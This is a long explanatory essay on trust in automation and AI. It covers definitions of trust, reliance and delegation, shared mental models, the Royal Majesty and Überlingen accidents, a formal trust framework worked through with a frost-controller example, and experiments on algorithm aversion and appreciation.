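# Trust in AI, shared mental models and delegation to automated systems

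## What do trust, reliance, delegation and a shared mental model mean?

Research on trust in automation studies how people come to depend on machines that do part of their work, and what goes wrong when they depend too much or too little. Older cases come from cockpits, ships' bridges and factory control rooms, while newer ones involve route planners, decision aids and AI agents. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much later work takes its definitions, defines automation as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

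People who use AI and automated systems seldom understand them completely. It is an open question whether understanding better why a system behaves as it does would make people more willing to depend on it, and a separate question whether they would then depend on it at the right times. Handing over work without any such understanding may sometimes be sensible too. People call most of this "trust" in everyday speech, so the terms need to be distinguished first.

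### Trust and its neighbours

For Lee and See, trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Trust does not apply when the outcome is certain or the person has nothing at stake.

Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of vulnerability itself. Lee and See prefer to define it as an attitude because this separates trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. They draw on the work of the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A researcher who equates trust with reliance will read every change in behaviour as a change in trust, when the operator may have been busy or confident of doing the job by hand.

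Reliance is acting on a system's output or letting the system act. It depends on more than trust. Someone who trusts her dishwasher completely may still wash a single cup in the sink because loading the machine takes more effort. A driver lost in a foreign city at night may follow a phone he thinks is unreliable because he has nothing else.

Delegation is narrower than reliance because it means giving a system authority to carry out a task, including some choice over how to do it. Someone who starts a robot vacuum cleaner and leaves the flat has delegated the cleaning, while someone who takes an umbrella after reading a weather forecast has only relied on the forecast. Delegation and trust do not always occur together. An employee whose firm makes her let a booking program choose her flights may think the program is poor, and a teacher may trust a marking program that school rules forbid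 her to use for grades.

How much a person has delegated to a system depends on whom the system is independent from and what it is independent to do. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, takes these two questions from earlier work on autonomy. The vacuum cleaner may be free to choose its path through the rooms but not whether to clean. Engineers have long used the term "supervisory control" for the arrangement in which a person sets the goals, watches whether things are going normally and steps in when they are not. Much delegation to machines has this form, so a person can delegate a task and still monitor it.

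Trust is something a person has in a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it can do what people rely on it to do. For example, a baker may trust a kitchen scale that reads fifty grams light, or distrust an accurate one. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness, and resolution is how finely that trust varies with differences in capability.

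All of this depends on the goal. For example, a person can consistently trust a translation program to translate a menu but not a contract.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which a person can base trust: performance, process and purpose.

Performance information is about what the system does now and has done in the past. For example, a driver may remember that the planner's arrival times were accurate to within five minutes on most of her last forty trips. She can know this without knowing how the planner works.

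Process information concerns how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Suppose the driver knows that her planner estimates the speed of traffic on each road from the phones moving along it, then searches for the fastest route. She can work out that its estimate for a lane where few people drive will be unreliable.

Purpose information covers why the developers built the system and whether they intended it for the present use. A route planner designed for cars may send a lorry towards a bridge that is too low for it. Purpose also includes the developers' motives. If the company earned money by steering drivers past certain shops, drivers would have reason to doubt the planner even if every predicted arrival time so far had been right.

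People reason from one kind of information to another. After forty good arrivals, a driver may infer that the system's method is sound, and a driver who knows the method can guess how well it will work on a road they have never taken. Lee and See expect trust to decline when the kinds of information conflict, and to be steadier when it rests on several kinds than on one. A driver who knows only the system's record has no other reason to trust it after a bad week.

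Most of the support for that last claim comes from research on people. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna argued in 1985 that trust between partners rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Zuboff's 1988 study of workers adapting to new technology found a similar progression, from trial and error to understanding to a leap of faith. Lee and See group fourteen studies under their headings, and apart from Zuboff's, nearly all concern trust between people or within organisations. Extending the findings to machines is a reasonable analogy, but it needed testing on machines. Later writers make a related distinction between intrinsic trust, which rests on a system's reasoning matching one's own expectations, and extrinsic trust, which rests on its tested or observed behaviour.

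### Mental models, and what it takes to share one

Users hold process information in what psychologists call a mental model, an internal picture of how something works that a person uses to explain and predict it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, credits the theory to Johnson-Laird's work in the early 1980s, though Craik had written of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943.

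A mental model is a simplified representation of a system, stored in long-term memory, that a person can use to simulate what would happen next. Leaving out most of the detail makes the model usable, since nobody could simulate a whole traffic system in their head. A driver who knows about a jam ahead knows something about the current situation, and she uses her mental model of traffic to predict that the jam will push cars into the side streets.

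Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they reconstruct it from interviews, quizzes, concept maps or observation, and they find only what they thought to ask about. According to the review, many experiments that claim to study shared mental models never measured one. In one case, the researchers gave the team a shared display and assumed that this produced a shared mental model of the task, but the experiment could not show whether it had.

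The idea of a *shared* mental model comes from research on human teams. Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed it in 1993 as a way to study team training. Their thought was that team members whose pictures overlap can predict what the others will need and do, and so can coordinate with less talk. They proposed as many as four models in each member's head. A driver and a passenger who are using a route planner to reach an airport would need all of them:

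- The equipment model covers the technical systems and how they work: what the planner can and cannot know about the roads.
- The task model covers what there is to do, the procedures and the possible outcomes: reach the terminal by six, with a stop for fuel.
- The team model covers what the other members are like: the driver hates motorways, and the passenger reads maps badly.
- The team interaction model covers roles and communication: who decides on a detour, and how late the planner announces a turn.

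Later work often folds the four into two, a model of the task and a model of the team.

For human teams, there is fairly good evidence that shared mental models predict performance. In a field study of 71 military combat teams by Lim and Klein, the similarity of members' models, both of the task and of the teamwork, predicted how well the teams performed. Several researchers leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared mental model, which does no harm for some purposes. For example, a rule of passing on the right in a corridor works only because everyone shares it. But accuracy matters for a model of an aircraft's flight characteristics, because a whole crew can agree and be wrong.

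Applying the idea to teams of people and AI systems is more complicated, because the person needs a mental model of the AI system and the system needs some representation of the person. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* puts this two-way modelling at the centre of its account. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team" here. He argues that calling a machine a teammate will mislead users about what it can deliver, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which keep the person visibly in charge. The National Academies committee kept the metaphor, arguing that a team is defined by interdependence in pursuit of a common goal, that soldiers have long worked with animals, and that the word doesn't imply equal authority. The dispute matters for design, but the idea of a shared model is usable whichever side is right. One definition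 in the review, by Jonker and colleagues, compares two models by the questions that both can answer and by how far the answers agree. A researcher can put such questions to a person and a program without deciding whether the program counts as a teammate.

Discussions of "shared understanding" between people and AI tend to conflate three situations. In the first, the person understands the system. The driver knows how her planner estimates speeds, although the planner has no record that she dislikes motorways. In the second, the system has a good model of the person. A music service may predict a listener's choices very well while the listener has no idea how. In the third, the person and the system have the same picture of the task. The driver and planner may have the same information about the destination, deadline and road conditions, though neither has a useful model of the other.

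Causal understanding of a system means knowing what produces its behaviour well enough to predict what will change when conditions change. This understanding belongs to the person, so the music service's model of its listener, however accurate, does not help the listener understand the service. A common picture of the task must do more than give both sides the same map. It gives causal understanding of the task only if it includes what drives the outcome, such as why a closed bridge slows the whole district. Even then, the person may not know how the system reaches its answers.

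Much of what feels like understanding is familiarity. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described people who press the clear key on a calculator many more times than necessary. The habit always works, but it isn't based on a correct idea of what the key does. Similarly, a driver may learn that her planner always underestimates Friday trips by ten minutes. She can predict its error well until the cause of the delay goes away. This familiarity is performance information, and it may be all anyone needs for a stable system in stable conditions. Causal understanding helps when something changes, provided it is correct.

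### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The older literature calls these misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines both terms by whether the choice to rely on an aid is rational. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid when relying on it would bring the better result, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would.

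Their own experiments found both misuse and disuse in similar tasks. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in it. When they saw a computer aid's answer before giving their own, they erred on 27 per cent of the pictures that the aid got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse than disuse. In other studies, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end they had to choose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons, and 81 per cent of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were still chose their own. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the first measures judgements of individual pictures and the second a single choice at the end. Pictures that the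 aid got wrong may also be hard for people, so some of the errors in the 27 per cent may have been the students' own rather than the result of following the aid. Still, the results are a reason not to describe people simply as too trusting or too suspicious of machines.

The standard example of over-reliance is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. On 10 June 1995, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

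The day before, shortly after departure, the ship's satellite positioning receiver had lost its signal, and investigators later found that the antenna had separated from its cable (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from course and speed. The NTSB explained in a separate letter that the autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted slowly west-southwest.

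The officers had several chances to notice. They plotted their hourly positions from the satellite receiver alone and treated Loran-C, an independent radio system, as a backup. The second officer told the NTSB that he did not use Loran-C to check the satellite positions. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and took it for the buoy. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye. He told the master that the ship had passed the buoy, without mentioning the glare, and the master did not ask. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

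The officers had plenty of performance information. The navigator had tested the equipment before sailing and found it in "perfect" order. But nobody on the bridge that evening acted on the process information that mattered, which was what the receiver does when it loses its satellites. The plotted chart, the autopilot and the officers all put the ship in the same place, but this agreement didn't help because all of them depended on one receiver. The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance first in its finding of probable cause, but it also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

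Under-reliance on automation can also be fatal. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns crews of nearby traffic and instructs them to climb or descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident bureau (BFU), states that the Boeing's crew descended as TCAS instructed. A Swiss air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they kept descending after TCAS advised them to climb. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's first TCAS instruction.

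According to FlightGlobal, the BFU noted that TCAS provides for only one procedure after such an advisory, which is to follow it. But the BFU also found that the rules crews had to work from were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes, along with a long-tolerated practice of leaving one controller on duty at night. The Tupolev's crew rejected a correct instruction from TCAS, so the case counts as under-reliance, but this does not show that they distrusted the system. They had less than a minute to choose between conflicting instructions from TCAS and a human controller.

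## Why would a shared causal understanding make people more willing to rely on a system?

Much writing on AI expects understanding to increase reliance, although an officer on the *Royal Majesty* who had remembered what the receiver does without its satellites would have relied on it less that evening. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, writers often call explainable AI (methods for showing how a system reaches its outputs) a prerequisite for close partnership between people and machines. The review treats a shared mental model as the goal of such explanation. The idea predates current AI. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) discuss three-stage definitions of trust in automation, in which the first stage is an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system. They credit this stage to Muir's 1987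 work.

Lee and See start from nearly the opposite position. In their account, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand it completely, so people trust partly because they don't fully understand. The two positions would conflict only if trust required understanding. A weaker and more plausible claim is that understanding makes people more willing to rely on a system than they would otherwise be.

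### The argument, premise by premise

The weaker claim rests on four premises:

1. To rely on a system when the outcome is uncertain, a person needs some expectation of what the system will do.
2. A track record gives expectations only for conditions like those in the record, while a causal model also gives them for new conditions.
3. If the system works through a task as the person would, her own sense of the task predicts what it will do.
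4. The better a person expects a system to do, the more willing she is to rely on it.

Suppose a plant nursery has a controller that rolls covers over the seedling beds when frost threatens. The grower has watched it make the right choice on thirty calm nights. Then a cold night with strong wind is forecast, and she can infer little from those thirty nights. But if she knows that wind stops cold air from settling on the beds, and that the controller takes wind into account, she can predict that it will leave the covers off and see why that would be right. She therefore goes to bed and lets it run, while a grower who knew only the controller's record might have stayed up.

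Few people would dispute that trusting a system involves anticipating what it will do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole account on this premise, treating trust as an attempt to anticipate the effects of a system's behaviour under risk.

The second premise has experimental support, though from a study of learning and not of trust. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to work a small control panel with switches, buttons and indicator lights. The goal was to make one light flash. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned that the panel controlled the "phaser bank" of the starship in *Star Trek*, and studied a diagram of how energy flowed from the power switch through a booster and two accumulators to the phasers. Both groups then had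 the same training in ten procedures, eight of them for malfunctions.

The group with the model learned faster and remembered the procedures better a week later, typically by about 20 per cent. Some of the procedures were deliberately inefficient, and this group found the short cuts far more often. In a second experiment, the participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Those with the model reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time. The others used trial and error, and their procedures were about as correct but took much more effort to find. Trial and error would do more harm in the nursery than on a toy panel, because each error would kill seedlings.

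The model in these experiments was fictional. A laboratory computer ran the panel, and there were no accumulators. The model helped because its structure matched the panel's behaviour, so people could use it to infer what to press. Kieras and Bovair argue that a model of a device helps only when it supports such inferences, which even a very superficial model can do. As a counter-example to broader claims, they note that almost everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the telephone network works.

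The third premise holds only if the person *knows* that the system works through the task as she does. If the controller accounts for wind and cloud exactly as the grower would, but the grower believes it is a simple timer, the similarity doesn't help her predict what it will do.

The argument depends on how the fourth premise, which sounds almost trivial, connects with the other three. Those three establish that the grower can predict the controller better, but not that she will predict good results. If she learns that the controller reads a single thermometer by the gate, and her newest beds lie in a hollow where cold air collects, she will understand the system better but rely on it less for those beds.

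In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a credit-scoring model is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then shows that it does better on some groups of applicants than on others. A loan officer can now trust it more for the first groups and has reason to distrust it for the rest, although its overall accuracy has not changed. The premises therefore support more willingness to rely on a system where the person's causal picture shows it doing well, and less where it shows the system doing badly. To conclude that willingness rises in general, we must also assume that most systems people come to understand turn out better than they had feared.

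### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

The second and third premises roughly match two sources of trust that Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic and intrinsic. Both concern trust in a particular "contract", their term for something a person relies on the system to do, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race.

Intrinsic trust is trust in a system because of how it reasons. It requires a person to understand how the system actually reached its decision, and the reasoning must match what she already believes good reasoning about the matter looks like. An explanation can help her understand the reasoning, but it cannot by itself make that reasoning match her beliefs.

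This is why a layperson may get nothing from even a very clear system. A decision tree is a chart of simple questions leading to an answer, and a small one is about as transparent as a program can be. A patient could follow every branch of a tree for choosing between two cancer drugs and still not know whether those are the questions a doctor should ask. Making the tree simpler would not help her, because she has no expectations of her own to compare it with.

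A person's expectations need not be expert ones. Someone who knows nothing about language technology may be quite sure that a program judging a text should not base its decision on the number of commas, and can gain some trust by learning that it doesn't. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a doctor can also earn trust by citing studies the patient could not understand, as long as the patient believes that the studies are respectable and support the doctor's claims. Intrinsic trust therefore varies with how much a person already believes about how the task should be done. This is a difficulty for the argument, because the people with the richest expectations are experts, who are often also the people who need the system least.

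Extrinsic trust comes from results. A patient may trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or who graduated from a school known for strict examinations, without following the doctor's reasoning. For AI systems, the evidence may be an expert's opinion, performance in actual use or scores on a test set. Jacovi and colleagues describe all of this as trust in the evaluation. The person has to believe that the cases used to evaluate the system resemble those she will give it, that the world has not changed much since the evaluation, and that the score measures what she cares about.

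Causal models also have a version of this limitation, although the second premise makes it sound unique to track records. The grower may have learned how her controller works from the manufacturer's leaflet, in which case her prediction for the windy night is only as good as the leaflet and her own knowledge of wind. She still has to assume that she has the causes right, though this is often better than assuming that tonight is like the other nights.

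### Putting numbers on willingness

*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea using three components. The first is the system's own model of the task, which determines what the system does. The second is a set of models that the person thinks the system might have, each with a probability. The third is the person's own model of the task, including her idea of the best way to do it.

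The person's own model supplies the contract, meaning the standard that she wants the system to meet. Her trust rises with the chance, as she sees it, that the system will meet this standard:

P(success) = the sum, over every model M she considers possible, of P(success if M is true) × P(M is true)

She then compares two values. Accepting the system's decision is worth

P(success) × (value of success) − (1 − P(success)) × (cost of failure)

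and declining is worth minus whatever declining costs her. She accepts if the first figure is higher.

Suppose the nursery grower thinks the controller is one of two kinds. The better kind forecasts frost from temperature, wind and cloud, and protects the seedlings on 95 per cent of risky nights. The worse kind follows a timetable and succeeds on 40 per cent. She gains 10 from a success and loses 30 from a failure. If she declines, she loses 2 because she has to get up and handle the covers herself. With these values, she should accept only if she puts the chance of success above 0.70.

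| Her belief that it is the better kind | Her chance of success | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | −3.0 | −2 | decline |
| 0.7, after seeing one good night | 0.787 | 1.5 | −2 | accept |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 5.8 | −2 | accept |

She starts with no idea which kind of controller she has, and declines to rely on it. One successful night is enough to change her choice, because a good controller is more than twice as likely as a bad one to produce it. Three in a row would raise her probability that the controller is good above 0.9. An explanation could do the same before she had seen it run for a single night, if it convinced her that the controller works from a forecast, as she would. In the framework, explanations and track records both move probability from one candidate model to another. Because she judges the candidates against her own model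 of the task, trust usually grows when probability moves towards those that resemble it. This is the formal counterpart of the third premise.

The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the new belief is true. Suppose that the beds lie in the cold hollow and the controller's real chance of success there is 0.5, which neither candidate model describes. Accepting is then worth −10 on average, 8 worse than declining, so the explanation has left the grower worse off by making her more willing to accept. Zahedi and colleagues call a level of trust appropriate when the person's estimate of the chance of success equals the real chance. By that definition, her trust was wrong even at the start, when her estimate was 0.675, but she was still doubtful enough to decline, which was the right choice.

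How much the grower loses by declining matters as much as the other figures. If getting up meant a loss of 4 instead of 2, she would accept at 0.675, even though her beliefs about the controller had not changed. Something similar may explain a pattern in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which drew on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students. The students had little trust in AI answers and complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on AI readily because, unlike a human expert, it was available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private. These are the students' own accounts of their reasons, so they don't measure the size of the effect, but they suggest that changing someone's understanding of a system may change her trust without changing her reliance.

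### The robot that took the long way round

Zahedi and colleagues also tested part of the framework. They recruited 123 people online and divided them into six groups of 18 to 22. Each participant played a technology buyer advising the head of a company on whether to buy a robot. The participants read about a task, saw a picture and answered fifteen questions about their trust in the robot. Then they watched a video of the robot at work, answered similar questions and made their recommendation.

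Each of the three tasks had one video in which things went well and one in which they went badly. In the performance task, the robot either lifted a heavy block onto another or failed to lift it. In the process task, it had to put a purple block in a bowl and, according to the instructions, should always work in the easiest way. In one video the robot used a purple block within easy reach, and in the other it ignored that block, cleared two red ones off a second purple block and used that instead. In the purpose task, the participant wanted the robot to help a friend win a block-stacking contest, and it helped either the friend or the rival.

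All three good videos raised trust. Trust in the robot that failed to lift its block fell sharply, by about one and a half standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). So far the results agree with the framework, but almost any theory of trust would have predicted them.

The roundabout robot is the more informative case. Its method did not match what participants had been led to expect, and the researchers predicted that trust would fall, but total trust rose by 0.65 standard deviations. Ratings of the robot's performance rose by 1.21, while ratings of its process hardly changed (0.10, not statistically significant). The evidence for the rise in total trust is moderate. The reported p-value of 0.02 comes from a test for a rise only, and a test for change in either direction would have given about 0.04.

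A simple explanation is that nobody had seen the robot do anything before the video, and afterwards they knew it could get a purple block into a bowl. Comparing the two process groups after their videos is a better test of whether a matching method matters. The group that saw the direct method rated the robot's process 0.75 standard deviations higher. Its total trust was also higher, but that difference could easily be chance in groups of 21 and 22. A shared idea of how to do the task seems to have affected people's opinion of the robot's method more clearly than their overall trust.

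The framework can accommodate this result if the participants' standard was simply "the block ends up in the bowl", since the roundabout robot met that standard. But on that reading the third premise explains less, at least when the person can see the outcome within a minute. A matching method should matter more when the outcome comes late or stays hidden, as with a medical prognosis, and none of the three tasks was like that.

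In the purpose task, participants lost some trust in a robot that helped their rival, but the drop was not statistically significant. The group had only 18 people, which may explain this, but the questions are a likelier cause. All five items meant to measure trust in the robot's purpose asked whether the participant had faith that it would complete its task, and none asked whom it was meant to help.

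The analysis covers the trust ratings and leaves out the recommendations to buy, so it tests how beliefs change trust but not the rule for accepting or declining. Other experiments have measured reliance itself.

### Trusting what one does not understand

Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, argue against the idea that people must know when a system makes errors before they trust it. They point out that people drive to work without knowing the technical conditions under which the engine would fail to start. They raise a parallel objection to what they call the theory of mental models. As they reconstruct it, the theory holds that trust requires a mental model and that a good mental model consists of explanations of how the system generates its outputs, so people who receive such explanations will see the system as trustworthy.

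Critics of this theory reply that people routinely trust automation they don't understand. They add that the theory doesn't specify how much detail users need and that, taken seriously, it would require ordinary users to acquire a developer's expertise. They also argue that it can't explain why people respond well to a plain statement of a system's confidence, which reveals nothing about how the system works.

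Dorsch and Moll's alternative is to treat a decision aid as an "epistemic quasi-partner", as though it were a partner in reasoning, while remembering that it cannot bear responsibility as a real partner can. They imagine two hikers who disagree at a crossroads, one who knows the mountains and one who knows only the navigation equipment. Before giving way, the one who knows the mountains would want to hear the other's reasons, how the recommendation would change in different circumstances, and how confident the other was. Dorsch and Moll think a decision aid should offer the same three things.

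The objection succeeds against the claim that understanding is necessary for trust, but the four premises do not depend on that claim. A driver may trust her car because it has started every morning for six years and passed its inspections, and learning how it works could still make her more willing to drive it over a mountain pass in January.

The objection also relies on a demanding idea of what a mental model is. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, uses an older distinction between structural mental models, which describe how a system works, and functional ones, which describe how a person can use it. The driver has no structural model of the ignition, but she knows that the car needs fuel, that a weak battery may fail on a cold morning and that wet roads lengthen her braking distance. These causal beliefs let her predict how the car will behave in new conditions.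 The participants with the phaser diagram had something similar.

People seem to form mental models of even very opaque systems. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), 22 people who used generative AI for emotional support described a mental model that helped them judge what the AI could do and decide what to discuss with it. One compared the AI to "Google but times 100".

One of the three things in the quasi-partnership proposal, learning how a recommendation would change if circumstances were different, comes close to what the theory of mental models requires. It gives users a causal understanding of the system at the level where they need it.

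If a loose comparison with a search engine counts as a mental model, then nearly everyone who relies on a system has one, and having one cannot explain why some people are more willing to rely on it than others. The argument has to be that a *better* model makes people more willing. The interviews offer less support for that claim, because a mental model can make someone comfortable without being accurate. Anyone who took the comparison with Google literally would expect answers to come from existing pages and would be badly prepared for an invented answer.

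### When both have the same thing wrong

Suppose the grower and her controller both use air temperature to judge how cold the seedlings are. This is a mistake because on a clear, still night, leaves lose heat to the sky and can become colder than the air around them. The thermometer reads two degrees above freezing, so the controller leaves the covers off, and the grower checks the reading and agrees. The controller's reasoning matches hers exactly, so both conditions for intrinsic trust are met, but frost kills the seedlings overnight.

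Agreement between a person and a system is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time. If they make all the same errors, they always agree, but they are right only 80 per cent of the time. The person then gains nothing from the second opinion, though it may feel like confirmation. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers, with their single receiver, were in this position.

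The framework of Zahedi and colleagues does not catch this kind of error, because it defines success by the person's own model of the task, which they note need not reflect the best way of doing it. If the grower counts a night as a success whenever the covers went on with the thermometer below zero, the controller may meet her standard every time while the seedlings die. Her trust would still qualify as appropriate, because it would equal the controller's real chance of meeting that standard.

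There is little direct evidence on shared error. Dorsch and Moll describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people predicted strangers' incomes with the help of a model. Neither the model's confidence nor graphs of what had influenced its prediction significantly improved people's accuracy. The researchers' explanation was that the same cases were difficult for both people and the model. This is related to sharing a false belief but is not the same, because a case may be hard simply when the data do not contain the answer.

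A 2019 study by Weerts and colleagues, also described by Dorsch and Moll, comes closer. Participants treated such graphs as support for the prediction when they found them intuitive, and as a reason for less confidence when they found them unintuitive. A person who does this consistently will accept a mistake that fits her own assumptions and doubt a correct answer that doesn't.

A defender of the argument can reply that its conclusion was only that shared understanding makes people more willing to rely on a system. Shared error does not refute that and, if anything, confirms it, because the grower was very willing. But few people who recommend shared understanding want willingness for its own sake, so this defence leaves out most of what made the argument attractive.

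A better reply is that a person can understand a system without agreeing with it. To predict the controller, the grower needs to know how it responds to a thermometer reading, but she doesn't need to believe that the reading is the right thing to use. A colleague who knows about heat loss on clear nights would predict the controller just as well, and would pull the covers over by hand. On this view, the third premise describes a shortcut, because a person can predict a system that works as she does without studying it. But the same resemblance makes the system less likely to catch her mistakes.

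The reply works for people who know enough to disagree with the system. It is less convincing for the grower, who has no reason to suspect the assumption she shares with the controller. Any honest explanation of how the controller works would include that assumption, and she would accept it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" only when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, and matching beliefs cannot establish that when the beliefs are false. She would need evidence that doesn't depend on the shared assumption, such as a reading from a thermometer placed on a leaf.

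## Do people in fact rely more on systems they understand?

Few experiments on this question check what people know about the system. Some researchers give participants an explanation and assume that it worked. Others ask participants how well they think they understand the system, which measures *felt* understanding. Researchers could test *actual* understanding by having participants predict what the system will do in new cases. The argument that a shared causal picture makes people more willing to rely on a system depends on actual understanding, but most of the evidence concerns felt understanding.

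Researchers also differ in what they count as willingness. Some record whether people followed the system, and others record only how much people trusted it or what they expected to do.

### After the first mistake

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students at Cameron University searched for a camouflaged soldier, much as in the 2001 experiments on misuse and disuse. The students considered the automated aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, but those who had learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more.

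Losing trust after one error can be rational. Suppose the nursery grower is 90 per cent sure that she has the better kind of frost controller, and then finds dead seedlings one morning. The worse kind fails on 60 per cent of risky nights and the better kind on 5 per cent, so her probability that she has the better kind falls from 0.9 to 0.43. Her estimate of the chance of success on the next risky night falls from 0.895 to 0.64. This is below the 0.70 needed to make relying on the controller worthwhile, so she goes back to handling the covers herself. Then she discovers that a mouse bit through the motor's cable, which would have stopped either kind. The failure is therefore no longer evidence of which kind she has, and she can rely on the controller again once she has repaired the cable.

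An explanation of why an aid errs should restore trust only if the cause is rare or the user can fix it. In the soldier studies, however, students who knew why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Knowing why an error happens is not enough to predict how often it will happen, but the students may have taken the explanation as reassurance that errors would be few. They had learned something about the aid, not just felt that they understood it, but they still didn't judge accurately how good it was.

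Researchers call people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err "algorithm aversion", a term associated with a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Their participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and a person's, either their own or another participant's. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) recounts that those who had seen the algorithm err turned against it but were more tolerant of human mistakes. They lost accuracy as a result, because the algorithm was better on average. The grower's arithmetic doesn't explain this double standard. People may feel they understand their own mistakes and so discount them, as the grower discounts the bitten cable, but that is a guess.

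Participants in the 2015 paper's control conditions, who had seen no results from the algorithm or the person, chose the algorithm more often. Other researchers have nevertheless cited the paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues tested this initial attitude directly by asking participants to make an estimate, giving them advice and letting them revise the estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice, as a fraction called the weight on advice. If someone guesses that a stranger in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and revises to 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so their weight on advice is 0.45.

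| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' next positions in the pop charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A stranger's weight, with advice from an algorithm or one other person | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

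These differences are moderate, a little over 0.4 standard deviations in the three experiments for which the researchers give that figure. In the last experiment, another 52 people chose their adviser, and 39 picked the algorithm. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the academics predicted the opposite.

The participants knew almost nothing about the algorithm, which just averaged other people's guesses. When the researchers asked 226 people what an algorithm is, the largest group, 42 per cent, described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. That is roughly right, but it would not help anyone predict this algorithm's output for a song. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health questions, cites several studies with a similar pattern, in which users say they need explanations but tend to trust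 algorithmic recommendations that come without any.

Aversion and appreciation are therefore less contradictory than they sound. People seem quite willing to rely on an algorithm they know nothing about until they see it fail. In a further experiment with 403 people, the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate than when it was another person's.

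### Why a doctor seems easier to understand

Sometimes people prefer human judgement even when they have not seen the algorithm fail. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a computer recommender with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. According to a 2016 Valley News column on the working paper, one of the studies recruited 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum. Gerdeman, in *It's No Joke*, describes 75 pairs, including spouses and close friends, and a set of 33 jokes.

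The recommender predicted better than strangers, friends and family, but people were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they believed that how humans make recommendations is easier to understand. This feeling of understanding is probably mistaken, since few people could explain how they know that a joke will make their brother laugh. The researchers conclude that people need to understand a recommender, in addition to it being accurate, but their finding supports only the weaker claim that people need to *feel* they understand it.

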